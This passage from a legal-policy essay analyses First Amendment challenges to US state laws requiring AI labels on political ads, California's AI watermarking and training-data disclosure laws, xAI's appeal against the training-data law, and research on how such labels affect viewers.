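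By 2026, AI had become a regular part of paid campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, had found 33 AI ads by May, according to its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. Of these, 48 percent disclosed the use of AI, 70 percent came from conservative or Republican sponsors, and 18 percent came from liberal or Democratic sponsors. By September 4, the group had counted at least 164 AI ads, with just under $80 million spent on them, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026).

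The total passed 220 ads in October, and most did not disclose the AI to voters, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Spending had passed $137 million by October 19, according to Chris Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026).

The Wesleyan group says that it undercounts, partly because many states do not require labels. Its totals also include ads with any AI-made visuals, not only deepfakes. Some of the ads plainly were deepfakes. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) describes one that showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11."

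These figures measure campaign spending, not its effect on votes. Ten days before the election, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the effect was yet to be seen. The courts' preference for counterspeech makes most sense for fakes like sponsored ads that run for weeks, because opponents have time to answer them. Kramer's calls, by contrast, reached their targets in about an hour, two days before the vote.

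## Mandatory AI labels in political ads: the law and the evidence

Most AI-made campaign ads in 2026 carried no AI label, and requiring one looks like the mildest response a state could choose. No state has yet won a final ruling upholding such a requirement. A narrow rule still has a fair chance of surviving in court if it covers only paid ads, applies equally to fakes that help and fakes that hurt a candidate, exempts satire, and requires only a few plain words about the picture. Few statutes now in force meet all these conditions.

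### The precedent of the "paid for by" line

The states' best authority is Part IV of *Citizens United*, the part of the case that Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, lost. The group wanted to air short television ads for its film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate. Federal law required such ads to say who was responsible for them, both aloud and on screen, and to state that no candidate had authorized them. The group, which won the rest of the case, objected that the disclaimer would take up four seconds of each ad, and two of its ads were only ten seconds long.

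Eight of the nine justices upheld the requirement. They reasoned that a disclaimer does not limit campaigning or stop anyone from speaking, and wrote that disclosure lets voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". A state defending an AI label would stress the word "messages".

In *No on E v. Chiu* (2023), the Ninth Circuit applied exacting scrutiny and refused to block a San Francisco rule on donor disclosure in political ads. The rule requires committees formed to support or oppose a ballot measure to name their top three donors of $5,000 or more in their ads. If one of those donors is itself a committee, the ad must also name that committee's top two donors. A committee argued that the second tier of names crowded out its message and discouraged donors. Several judges dissented when the full court declined to rehear the case. The decision binds federal trial judges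 in states including California, Hawaii and Montana.

In 2025, the Tenth Circuit, which covers New Mexico and Colorado, upheld New Mexico's rule requiring disclosure of the major funders of significant election ads. The Babylon Bee's *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026) cites that ruling to argue that the state already has better tools than an AI label.

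In December 2025, Judge James Browning of the federal trial court in New Mexico blocked some of Albuquerque's rules for political committees as applied to the groups that sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Extends Hold on Albuquerque's Political Committees Rules* (2025). The groups also challenged a rule requiring ads to name five top donors and two secondary ones. They argued that the city clerk had no authority to impose it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Center for Civic Action v. City of Albuquerque*.

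### Naming the speaker and describing the message

Most arguments against label laws start from the difference between a sponsor line, which names the speaker, and an AI label, which comments on the message.

Even a requirement that speakers identify themselves can violate the First Amendment. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 under a law requiring campaign literature to name its author. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Supreme Court ruled for her 7–2, reasoning that an author's name is part of a document's content, which the author may include or leave out.

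*McIntyre* and *Citizens United* are consistent if the speaker's situation matters. McIntyre was one person with a few leaflets, while Citizens United was an organization buying airtime. On that reading, a label rule for paid ads is close to *Citizens United*. A rule that covers a private person's Facebook post, as California's and Hawaii's did, is much closer to *McIntyre*.

The Bee relies most on *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past collections had gone to charity. The figure was true, but the Court held that requiring fundraisers to state it changed the content of their pitch, and it therefore treated the rule as a content-based regulation of speech. The Court also noted that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals, which is a fact about the speaker.

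In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against two notices that California required from pregnancy centers that oppose abortion. Licensed centers had to post that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and unlicensed centers had to disclose that they had no license. The second notice is the closer parallel to an AI label because it was a true statement about the speaker's own operation. It failed even under *Zauderer*, the lenient test. California had shown only a hypothetical risk that women were confused, and a "Choose Life" billboard would have needed 29 words of government text in as many as 13 languages. A state that wants its AI label to survive therefore needs real evidence of confusion and a short label.

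In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit ruled for newspapers that had challenged a Maryland law passed after Russia's interference in the 2016 election. The law required larger websites to publish who had bought each political ad and for how much, and to keep records for state inspectors. The court did not choose between strict and exacting scrutiny, because it thought the law failed both. One reason was that the Russian operatives had relied mainly on unpaid posts, which the law did not cover.

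AI label laws that bind the advertiser and exempt the broadcaster avoid Maryland's main mistake, which was putting the duty on the press. They are still open to the objection that they don't cover unpaid posts. A legislature that limits its rule to paid ads to avoid conflict with *McIntyre* leaves out the parody posts and robocalls that prompted most of these laws.

The line between speaker and message is also less clear than the challengers suggest. "Made with AI" is a fact about how an ad was produced, much as "paid for by" is a fact about its funding. Montana's required wording, "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful", is instead a judgment about the ad. The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which Park cited for strict scrutiny, concerned a duty on platforms to report how they define and police categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The use of a video generator is usually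 less open to dispute than those categories are. A judge would therefore have room to treat a short production label the same way as San Francisco's donor list.

### New Mexico's rule in court

New Mexico will probably produce the next ruling on this question. Its 2024 law, HB 182, requires anyone who creates an election communication containing "materially deceptive media" to label it as "manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". The term covers media made at least partly with AI that show a person, without their consent, doing or saying something that did not happen. The State Ethics Commission can seek penalties of up to $1,000 per violation and $20,000 in total. A separate rule makes it a crime to knowingly distribute unlabeled fakes within 90 days of an election in order to mislead voters.

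Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham asked New Mexico's attorney general whether the law was constitutional. Torrez (2025), in *Facial Constitutionality of HB 182*, replied with the fullest official defense of an AI label to date. He wrote that *Citizens United* calls for exacting scrutiny because the law bans nothing, and that the label is brief, factual, and gives viewers information they cannot get for themselves. He also made the good point that people who cannot detect a fake are in a poor position to answer it with counterspeech.

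Torrez made one large exception, for satire. He reasoned that satire by its nature is unlikely to mislead a reasonable viewer, so labeling it serves no purpose, and he concluded that this part of the law is likely unconstitutional. In defending the rest, he applied the test for sponsor disclosures to AI labels without explaining why both deserve the same test. He wrote in July 2025, before Mendez's final ruling on AB 2839 and Park's ruling on Act 191.

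On August 4, 2026, The Babylon Bee posted a spoof travel ad for New Mexico. In the ad, an AI version of David Thomson, a state supreme court justice who faced a retention vote in November, rules against the First Amendment, the Second, and "any other amendment that lets people do things". The Bee refused to add the required AI label and sued a week later. It asked the court to block the label rule in general, and its vaguer terms as applied to The Bee.

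Its viewpoint argument depends on the consent clause. As with Minnesota's law, candidates will consent to flattering fakes but not to hostile ones, so in practice only critics need the label. Torrez had defended the clause by arguing that a person who approves a portrayal adopts its words, so voters are less misled about what that person thinks. This reasoning works for invented speech but works badly for invented deeds, since a candidate could consent to an AI-generated scene that shows them filling sandbags at a flood they never visited.

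The Bee also cites *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Kelly* (2021), in which the Tenth Circuit struck down a Kansas law against lying to get control of an animal facility. The court held that false speech loses protection only when it directly causes a harm the law recognizes. That precedent and the ruling on funder disclosure both bind the trial judge, who will have to decide which of the two laws an AI label requirement resembles.

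The brief overstates parts of its case. It states that the attorney general "already admitted this law likely violates the First Amendment", but Torrez said so only of the satire provision and defended the rest. It also calls the required label large, but the statute asks for a size that is "easily readable". Its best point is that the label rule applies even if the fake could not deceive anyone and its maker did not mean it to. An AI cartoon of a candidate riding a dinosaur would apparently need a label. Torrez read the law as aimed at realistic deepfakes, but the word "realistic" does not appear in the definition.

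The commission called the suit "baseless" and said that it had never enforced the label rule against political satire, according to The Washington Times (2026). It has asked Judge David Urias to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. That request and The Bee's request for an injunction were both pending on October 5, the commission's director told state legislators (Farris, 2026, *Updates on significant disclosure and nondisclosure cases*). Kohls lost at this stage in Minnesota, but unlike The Bee, he had labeled his videos. A record of not enforcing a rule is also weaker grounds for dismissal than a promise not to enforce it, and even a promise did not end the Montana case.

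### How Vermont responded to the California ruling

Vermont's legislators had Mendez's 2025 opinion on file when they finished their own label law, S.23, which the governor signed on March 5, 2026. As early as February 2025, Rik Sehgal, a lawyer for the legislature, had warned senators that Mendez's first order in the California litigation found a disclosure requirement burdensome, according to VTDigger's *Senate bill would regulate use of deepfakes in leadup to Vermont elections* (2025). Brian Collamore, the committee chair, said a ban seemed more effective. VermontBiz's *Vermont would take 'first logical step' with new AI bill* reported that the sponsors kept to disclosure out of caution about the First Amendment.

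The House amended the bill too late in the 2025 session for the Senate to act, Collamore explained at a meeting on January 16, 2026 (transcribed by Golden Dome VT, 2026). Citizen Portal's *Senate committee tweaks S.23 on synthetic election media* (2026), an AI-written account of the meeting, reports that Sehgal explained Mendez's decision to the committee and raised two of the judge's suggestions for a narrower law, which were to cover only demonstrably false statements of fact and to let only harmed candidates sue. A House member also urged precision because a December 2025 presidential order had set up a federal task force to review state AI laws.

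The final text, in the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026), borrows from both suggestions. For 90 days before an election, nobody may knowingly distribute an unlabeled realistic fake of either of two kinds:

- a fake of a candidate that injures a candidate's reputation
- a fake of anyone that "attempts to unduly influence" the election by giving voters "materially false information"

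The second kind would fit the Biden robocall. The first is narrower than the version in the Vermont Senate's *Senate proposal of amendment to House proposal of amendment*, which would have covered a fake of any person if it injured a candidate's reputation.

Under Vermont's law, only a candidate whom the fake misrepresents can sue privately, and only for a court order, not money. Prosecutors can also enforce the law. Satire and parody need no label. The Reason Foundation's *Vermont attempts to regulate political AI deepfakes* describes this exemption as an attempt to overcome the obstacles other states had met. The law requires actual injury to reputation, whereas California's AB 2839 required only likely injury.

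Vermont's law still has several features that failed in court in California. It covers unpaid posts by anyone. The label must stay on screen for the whole video and must state that digital technology produced or manipulated the media and that the events shown did not happen. In audio, it must run at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes, the same schedule as the California rule that Mendez spared in 2024 and struck down in 2025. The law covers fakes that injure a candidate, but it covers flattering ones only if they are meant to sway the election with false information. Committee members asked about flattering fakes in January, but the enacted wording leaves the question open.

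The enforcement provisions could also burden speakers. An attorney general or local prosecutor who has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law can demand documents and sworn answers, and anyone who hides or destroys material to avoid the demand faces a fine of up to $5,000. An exempt satirist could still receive such a demand weeks before an election and would have to ask a court to stop it. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits objected to older laws against campaign lies partly because of burdens like these.

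Vermont has more favorable precedent for mandatory labels than the western states do. Its federal judges must follow the Second Circuit, which upheld the state's sponsor-identification rules under exacting scrutiny in *Vermont Right to Life Committee v. Sorrell* (2014).

### The surviving statutes side by side

Florida's 2024 law differs from Vermont's, though neither appears to have drawn a lawsuit. Florida's covers political ads that use generative AI to show a real person doing something that did not happen, if the maker intended to injure a candidate or deceive people about a ballot issue. The required label states only that the ad was created "in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence". Leaving it out is a misdemeanor for whoever paid for, sponsored or approved the ad.

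| Law | Speech covered | Flattering fakes covered? | Label size in video | Satire | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (struck down) | Paid and unpaid | No | As large as the largest other text | Needs a label | Any viewer, candidates, committees, election officials |
| Hawaii Act 191 (struck down) | Paid and unpaid | Yes | As large as the largest other text | Needs a label | Authorities, person depicted, candidates, voter groups |
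| Montana SB 25 (blocked for two plaintiffs) | Paid or sponsored | Disputed | 4 percent of picture height | Exempt | Commissioner, candidates, parties |
| New Mexico HB 182, label rule (in force, challenged) | Paid and unpaid | Yes, unless the person consented | "Easily readable" | Needs a label | Ethics Commission |
| Vermont Act 75 (in force) | Paid and unpaid | Only if materially false and meant to sway the vote | "Easily readable" | Exempt | Prosecutors, candidate depicted |
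| Florida (in force) | Political advertising | Not in candidate races | 4 percent of picture height | No exemption | Prosecutors; anyone may file a complaint |

Each surviving law fixes some of the defects that judges have found and keeps others. Florida's law has the most neutral wording and doesn't cover most private speech, but it punishes only hostile fakes of candidates, has no satire exemption, and lets any opponent start a proceeding. Vermont's protects satirists and limits private lawsuits, but it covers posts by private individuals. Colorado's 2024 law defines AI-generated fakes as content that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful", according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Political Advertising "Deepfakes"* (2024). The phrase does less harm in a definition than in Montana's label, which viewers have to read.

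Montana's SB 25 does well in several columns of the table, but Watters still found that it failed strict scrutiny, which applied because the law was content-based. Every election label law is content-based in that sense, so better drafting alone will not be enough for one to survive a challenge. A state also has to persuade a court to use the lighter test.

A state's best argument for requiring AI labels is that "paid for by" rules are content-based too. They apply only to ads about candidates or ballot measures, and an official has to read the ad to know whether they apply. Courts have still reviewed them under exacting scrutiny since *Reed*. A state can argue that if a law's subject doesn't trigger strict scrutiny there, it shouldn't for an AI label on the same ads. Challengers answer, citing *Riley*, that a label on the message alters the message. The label's wording matters a good deal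 to that question. A law like Florida's, rewritten to cover fakes on every side and to exempt satire, would be a far better test than any law judges have reviewed.

### Other suits

State appeals courts do not appear to have ruled on an election deepfake law, so nearly all of the case law comes from federal trial judges. In a pending federal case, Citizens Alliance of North Dakota and its founder, Brandon Prichard, are challenging a broader North Dakota law that makes it illegal to knowingly publish false information in political ads.

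On April 30, 2026, Judge Daniel Traynor dismissed the claims against North Dakota's attorney general and ethics commission, ruling that they were protected by the Eleventh Amendment, which limits federal lawsuits against states. He let the case continue against a county prosecutor, according to Bloomberg Law's *North Dakota AG Sheds Suit Over Political False Advertising Law* (2026). Traynor is bound by *281 Care*, the Eighth Circuit ruling against Minnesota's law on false ballot-question claims, which gives the challengers a strong argument. If they win, the state would have more reason to rely on disclosure than on punishing lies.

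### What labels do to viewers

Whether labels inform anyone matters under any test a court applies. Researchers have found that labels reduce belief in a fake somewhat, but much of its influence remains.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less worth sharing, though the effect was only about a third as large as that of a "false" label. The label lowered ratings whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. People seemed to assume that AI had written the labeled headlines entirely without supervision. A label about a picture in a campaign ad could therefore cast doubt on an accurate claim printed beside it, as Bartel's lawyers feared in Montana.

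In three experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026), each with 175 to 275 participants, people watched a deepfake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first read a warning that the video was fake, and many who believed the warning still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt. The finding supports the testimony of California's expert that deepfakes are "sticky", but it also weakens a state's case for using labels as the remedy.

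Labels do even less to make arguments less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy, which moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling readers that an AI had written the messages made no significant difference, although about 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it. Readers can weigh an argument without caring who wrote it, but a video is good evidence only if the event happened. The result is therefore of little use for predicting how labels would affect a fake confession, but it matters for any law that would label AI persuasion in general.

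### What labels do to the candidate who uses them

AI labels may have the most effect on the candidates who comply. Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues (2024), at New York University, showed about 1,000 people ads from invented candidates, with Florida's label, Michigan's label or none. Michigan's label says that the content has been manipulated and that the speech or conduct did not occur. Viewers who saw a label thought less of the candidate who had made the ad, including when the ad attacked an opponent.

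A state can argue that a label that makes deceptive campaigns lose votes is working as intended without banning anything. Challengers can reply that campaigns that used AI harmlessly also lose votes, and that *Riley* and *NIFLA* protect speakers from being forced to undermine their own messages. The challengers' case is stronger against a law that requires labels for any use of AI than against one limited to realistic false depictions of real people.

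A label's wording affects how heavy the penalty is likely to be. Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2023) asked more than 5,000 people in five countries which kinds of content various labels described. Respondents associated "AI generated" with how content was made, and "manipulated" and "deepfake" with content meant to mislead. The labels in Vermont and New Mexico both use "manipulated". A legislature that wants a court to see its label as a plain statement of fact should drop that word.

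This evidence does not show that labels are useless, and a state does not have to prove that they change votes. The Supreme Court upheld sponsor lines because they inform voters, and it did not require experimental evidence that voters reacted to them. But Watters, Park and Mendez all required close tailoring, and a label that burdens the speaker while leaving much of the deception in place is hard to defend under that standard. The same evidence would probably be enough under exacting scrutiny, because voters who are even modestly more skeptical of a realistic fake are better informed.

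Courts are most likely to accept a labeling rule limited to paid ads, but such a rule could make an unlabeled fake in an ordinary post more believable if AI labels work like warnings on false headlines. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) put "false" warnings on some fabricated headlines and left others unmarked. People considered sharing 16 percent of the marked headlines and 36 percent of the unmarked ones, compared with 30 percent of fabricated headlines in a group that saw no warnings. Sharing of the unmarked headlines apparently rose because readers took the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked them.

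## Provenance and transparency duties for AI companies

Judges have treated label rules as compelled political speech because the rules burden the speaker. A state can instead regulate the company that makes the AI tool. It can require the company to put a hidden mark in every image the tool produces, to give the public a way to check for the mark, or to publish facts about how it built the tool. Someone who makes a campaign video with the tool then doesn't have to add a label and breaks no law by posting the video.

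No court appears to have ruled on a hidden-mark requirement. The closest rulings, on other facts that businesses must disclose, suggest that such a requirement would fare much better in court than the election deepfake laws have. However, a hidden mark would help a voter who is simply watching a video much less than those laws would.

### What California requires

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, is the leading example of a law imposing these duties. In October 2025 another law, AB 853, delayed its start from January to August 2, 2026, and added duties for online platforms (Orrick, *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws*, 2025). The European Union's transparency rules for AI content started at the same time as California's. According to Maxwell's *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*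 (2026), state senator Josh Becker, who sponsored SB 942, had worked with EU lawmakers.

The original version was in force for less than two months. On September 30, 2026, California enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately and rewrote much of the Act. It removed a threshold that had limited the Act to AI systems with more than a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The duties now arrive in stages:

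| Who | Main duty | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Companies whose generative AI systems Californians can use | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that checks for it | August 2, 2026 |
| Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data in the content they distribute | January 1, 2027 |
| Sites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the hidden mark | January 1, 2027 |
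| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Give users the option of a hidden mark in what they record | January 1, 2028 |

Under SB 1000, the hidden mark must convey the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content (CalMatters, 2026). The mark must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Companies must include it only as far as technically feasible, and they can skip it for minor edits such as cropping. The Act does not require marks in text.

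The checking tool lets anyone submit a file or link and find out whether that company's system made or altered it. TechInformed points out that this is narrower than a general AI detector. If one company's tool finds nothing, the file may still have come from another company's system.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue. This avoids a weakness Mendez found in AB 2839, which let any viewer sue.

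Nobody appears to have challenged the Act in court, and AI Law Wiki's *California AI Transparency Act* listed no major litigation as of mid-2026. The affected companies have been fairly content with it. SB 1000 had no registered opposition when it reached an Assembly committee in June, and TechNet, a technology trade group, asked only for changes.

### Why the legislature dropped the visible label

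SB 942 had also required companies to offer users an optional visible label, but SB 1000 deleted that requirement. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), Becker argued that visible labels imply that unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. That fits what Pennycook and colleagues found with warnings on false headlines.

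The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which otherwise liked the bill, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for people to tell where content came from. The objection is reasonable, because to use a hidden mark, a voter must first suspect a clip, then work out which company's system might have made it, and then upload it to the right tool. Few voters will do that, though journalists and fact-checkers will.

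### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013, also from 2024, requires AI developers to post on their websites a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their systems. The summary must address twelve topics, including who owns or supplied the data, how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or AI-generated data.

The law has become the main test of whether a state can make an AI company publish facts about its product, though it does not concern elections. Musk's xAI sued around the first deadline, January 1, 2026. On March 4, Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his opinion.

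Bernal first concluded that the required summaries were probably commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech. He reasoned that they help people decide which AI model to use or rely on. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, may want to know whether a model's training included medical data.

xAI argued that California was really trying to influence what its models say. It quoted a passage about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal replied that the passage came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute tried to control a model's output. Some people might choose models by the politics of their training data, he wrote, but consumers are entitled to do so.

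He then had to choose between two tests for commercial speech. The more lenient one, *Zauderer* review, lets a state require factual, uncontroversial statements. The other, a form of intermediate scrutiny from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), requires the state to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Bernal wrote that he might be inclined to call the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he chose *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising.

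California's win was narrow. Judge Bernal found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not that it would probably prevail, which a preliminary injunction requires. He thought the evidence might yet show that high-level summaries do little for consumers. He also noted that satisfying consumers' curiosity is generally not a substantial enough interest by itself.

xAI also called the law vague, partly because it does not define "dataset". Bernal was unpersuaded, since xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty and the statute listed what a summary must contain.

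### The Ninth Circuit appeal

In its opening brief in May 2026, xAI called Bernal's ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). It wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny and argues that California is taking its trade secrets without compensation.

California replied in July that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The state also argues that the summaries are ordinary product facts that help people see where a system's biases or limits might come from. It says xAI has not named any trade secret it would have to publish.

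The most detailed answer to xAI comes from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for the state with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The main disputes are these:

- **What counts as commercial speech.** xAI argues that the category covers only speech that proposes a sale. The nonprofit answers that the Supreme Court said commercial speech is "usually" defined that way, and that the Ninth Circuit has long treated required product information as commercial.
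- **Reports to an agency.** Bernal relied on *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report pricing information to the state. xAI says that a report to an agency differs from a public statement. The nonprofit answers that Oregon's agency then published the information. But Oregon withheld trade secrets, and AB 2013 makes no such exception.
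- **Economic motive.** xAI says it has no business reason to publish the summaries. That is true of most required disclosures, including health warnings on cigarettes, so it can't be what makes speech noncommercial.
- **The reach of *Zauderer*.** xAI wants to confine the lenient test to misleading advertising. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), however, the Ninth Circuit held that a state may require factual disclosures for other reasons too.

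*CTIA* is the strongest authority for California because it binds the three judges hearing the appeal. It also makes Bernal's choice of *Central Hudson* hard to defend, so the appeal could give the state a better precedent than the ruling it won in the trial court.

xAI is on firmer ground when it asks how far the state's power extends. The twelve topics are only a minimum, so a summary may have to cover more. If any fact that might interest a buyer is fair game, the state could demand almost anything. When the judges heard the case on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where that power ends, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

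The summaries published so far are so general that they weaken both sides' arguments. OpenAI's groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material and information from users, and xAI's is similar. These categories don't appear to reveal trade secrets. They also don't appear to help consumers choose between the two companies, which matters if the judges keep Bernal's test.

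The Ninth Circuit had not ruled as of November 28. It is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so its ruling may leave the constitutional question open. Bernal has paused the case in his court, and the duty to publish remains in force. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, notes that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have been working to comply.

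### New York's notice about algorithmic pricing

New York requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm uses their personal data to set an individual price. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued, and in October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal trial court in Manhattan dismissed its First Amendment claim.

White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* presents this ruling and Bernal's as an emerging consensus that judges will treat AI disclosure laws as regulations of commercial speech and apply intermediate scrutiny. Both rulings treat the laws as regulating commercial speech, but Rakoff applied the more lenient *Zauderer* test instead of intermediate scrutiny. Judges in New York follow the Second Circuit, which, like the Ninth Circuit in *CTIA*, does not limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception.

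The New York notice is an easier case than AB 2013 because it is one true sentence about how the seller set a price, shown next to that price. Customers may find it useful or upsetting, but the business can't plausibly claim that it states an opinion.

### When a transparency law compels political speech

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which Park relied on to strike down Hawaii's law, reached the opposite result. California's AB 587 required social media companies to report to the state on how they moderate posts. The trial judge had upheld it under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and ordered a preliminary injunction.

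The problem was that the reports required companies to say whether and how they defined categories that the legislature had chosen, such as hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalization. A company with no policy on "misinformation" would have had to take a position on the word. The judges concluded that this forced companies to reveal opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". They also indicated that a company's existing terms of service and moderation rules may be commercial speech. California could therefore probably have required platforms to post the rules they already had.

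The Ninth Circuit took a similar view that year of a California law on children's online safety. The law made companies report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content, which required them to judge other people's speech.

The newest AI laws could face similar challenges. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and SB 53 also requires them to disclose publicly how they assess and reduce risks. Which tests a developer ran is a factual matter, but a law that requires the developer to say how dangerous it thinks its system is, in terms the state has chosen, is closer to AB 587.

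### What decides the level of scrutiny

In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, suggest that judges more readily accept requirements to disclose how a product works than requirements to call the product harmful or otherwise undercut the company's message. They present this as a pattern in the cases, not a formal rule.

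The Ninth Circuit's health cases fit the pattern. In *CTIA* it let Berkeley require phone retailers to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. It later blocked cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists disagree about the risk. So "controversial" has come to include scientific disputes as well as political ones.

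A Ninth Circuit ruling from November 2026 supports the same conclusion. The court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked required reports on other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). A company can measure its own emissions or calculate them from its energy bills. Estimating its suppliers' emissions, or predicting how the climate will affect its finances, takes much more judgment.

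A factual disclosure requirement can still face strict scrutiny. A label saying that Kohls's Harris video was manipulated would have been accurate, but Mendez applied strict scrutiny because Kohls was making a political joke and not selling anything. A state therefore needs to limit required disclosures to facts that a company can look up about something it offers to the public. A requirement is legally vulnerable if it demands an opinion or attaches even a plain fact to someone's political message.

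### Applying the tests to a hidden watermark

California's hidden mark does well on most of these points. The date and the name of an AI system are facts about the company's product, and the company does not have to say whether an image is misleading, harmful or political. The mark also takes up no space in the picture, so it avoids the objection to oversized labels.

The Act also applies to pictures regardless of what they show, so it is not content-based in the way the election deepfake laws were. Requiring someone to state particular information can itself count as content-based, but courts need not apply strict scrutiny when the speech is commercial.

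Whether a watermark is commercial speech is less clear. Bernal reasoned that training-data summaries help people choose among AI models. A watermark mostly helps people who come across a file later and may never use the model. California could argue that a watermark, like a country-of-origin label on meat, is ordinary product information. An AI company could reply that shoppers read the meat label before paying, while someone watching a video is not buying anything from the company.

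A challenger to SB 1000 would also have better evidence of the legislature's purpose than xAI had. Bernal dismissed the remark about biased data because it was not in the statute, but SB 1000's findings describe provenance as vital to fighting "misinformation and disinformation as it relates to public health, election integrity" and fraud. A company could cite this to argue that California's real concern is political speech. The argument would probably fail, because the mark does not show whether an image is true, but a legislature could avoid it by basing its findings on fraud and consumer information.

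Users could also object. Each mark includes a unique identifier and the time of creation, so a satirist might fear that someone could trace an anonymous video to an account. *McIntyre*, the Ohio leaflet case, protects anonymous political speech. The Act partly addresses this concern by barring the checking tool from showing personal information without consent. But it does not specify what the identifier refers to, and it does not expressly forbid companies from keeping private records that link identifiers to accounts. Banning such records would make the law easier to defend.

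Courts would likely apply *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*, and a hidden mark would probably pass either test. The Ninth Circuit's decision on AB 2013 could change this prediction.

### How much the technical limits matter in court

Hidden marks are easy to lose. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a screenshot, file compression or ordinary editing software can strip a watermark. TechInformed notes that people can also remove metadata that follows C2PA, the main industry standard for provenance data, although pairing it with an invisible watermark can help recover the metadata.

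Open models leave another gap, because someone who downloads one can run a modified copy that adds no mark. The people most determined to deceive voters are the most likely to do this. From January 2027, California will forbid hosting sites from knowingly offering systems that don't add marks, but the ban won't cover copies already on people's computers or sites outside the state's jurisdiction.

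How much it matters that a mark can be removed depends on the constitutional test. Under *Zauderer*, the requirement must only be reasonably related to the state's purpose, and a mark that survives in many files meets that standard. Under *Central Hudson*, the requirement must directly advance the purpose, so a company could argue that a mark anyone can strip with a screenshot does little. The state would answer that most people never try to strip it. Under strict scrutiny, the gaps could invalidate the requirement, as gaps in the town's sign code did in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*.

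A provenance mark could not help voters who heard the fake Biden in the New Hampshire robocall, because they were on the phone and had no file to check. If the mark had survived, an investigator with the original recording might have used it to confirm within minutes that the audio came from ElevenLabs. California would do better to defend its law as a help to investigators and journalists than as protection for voters.

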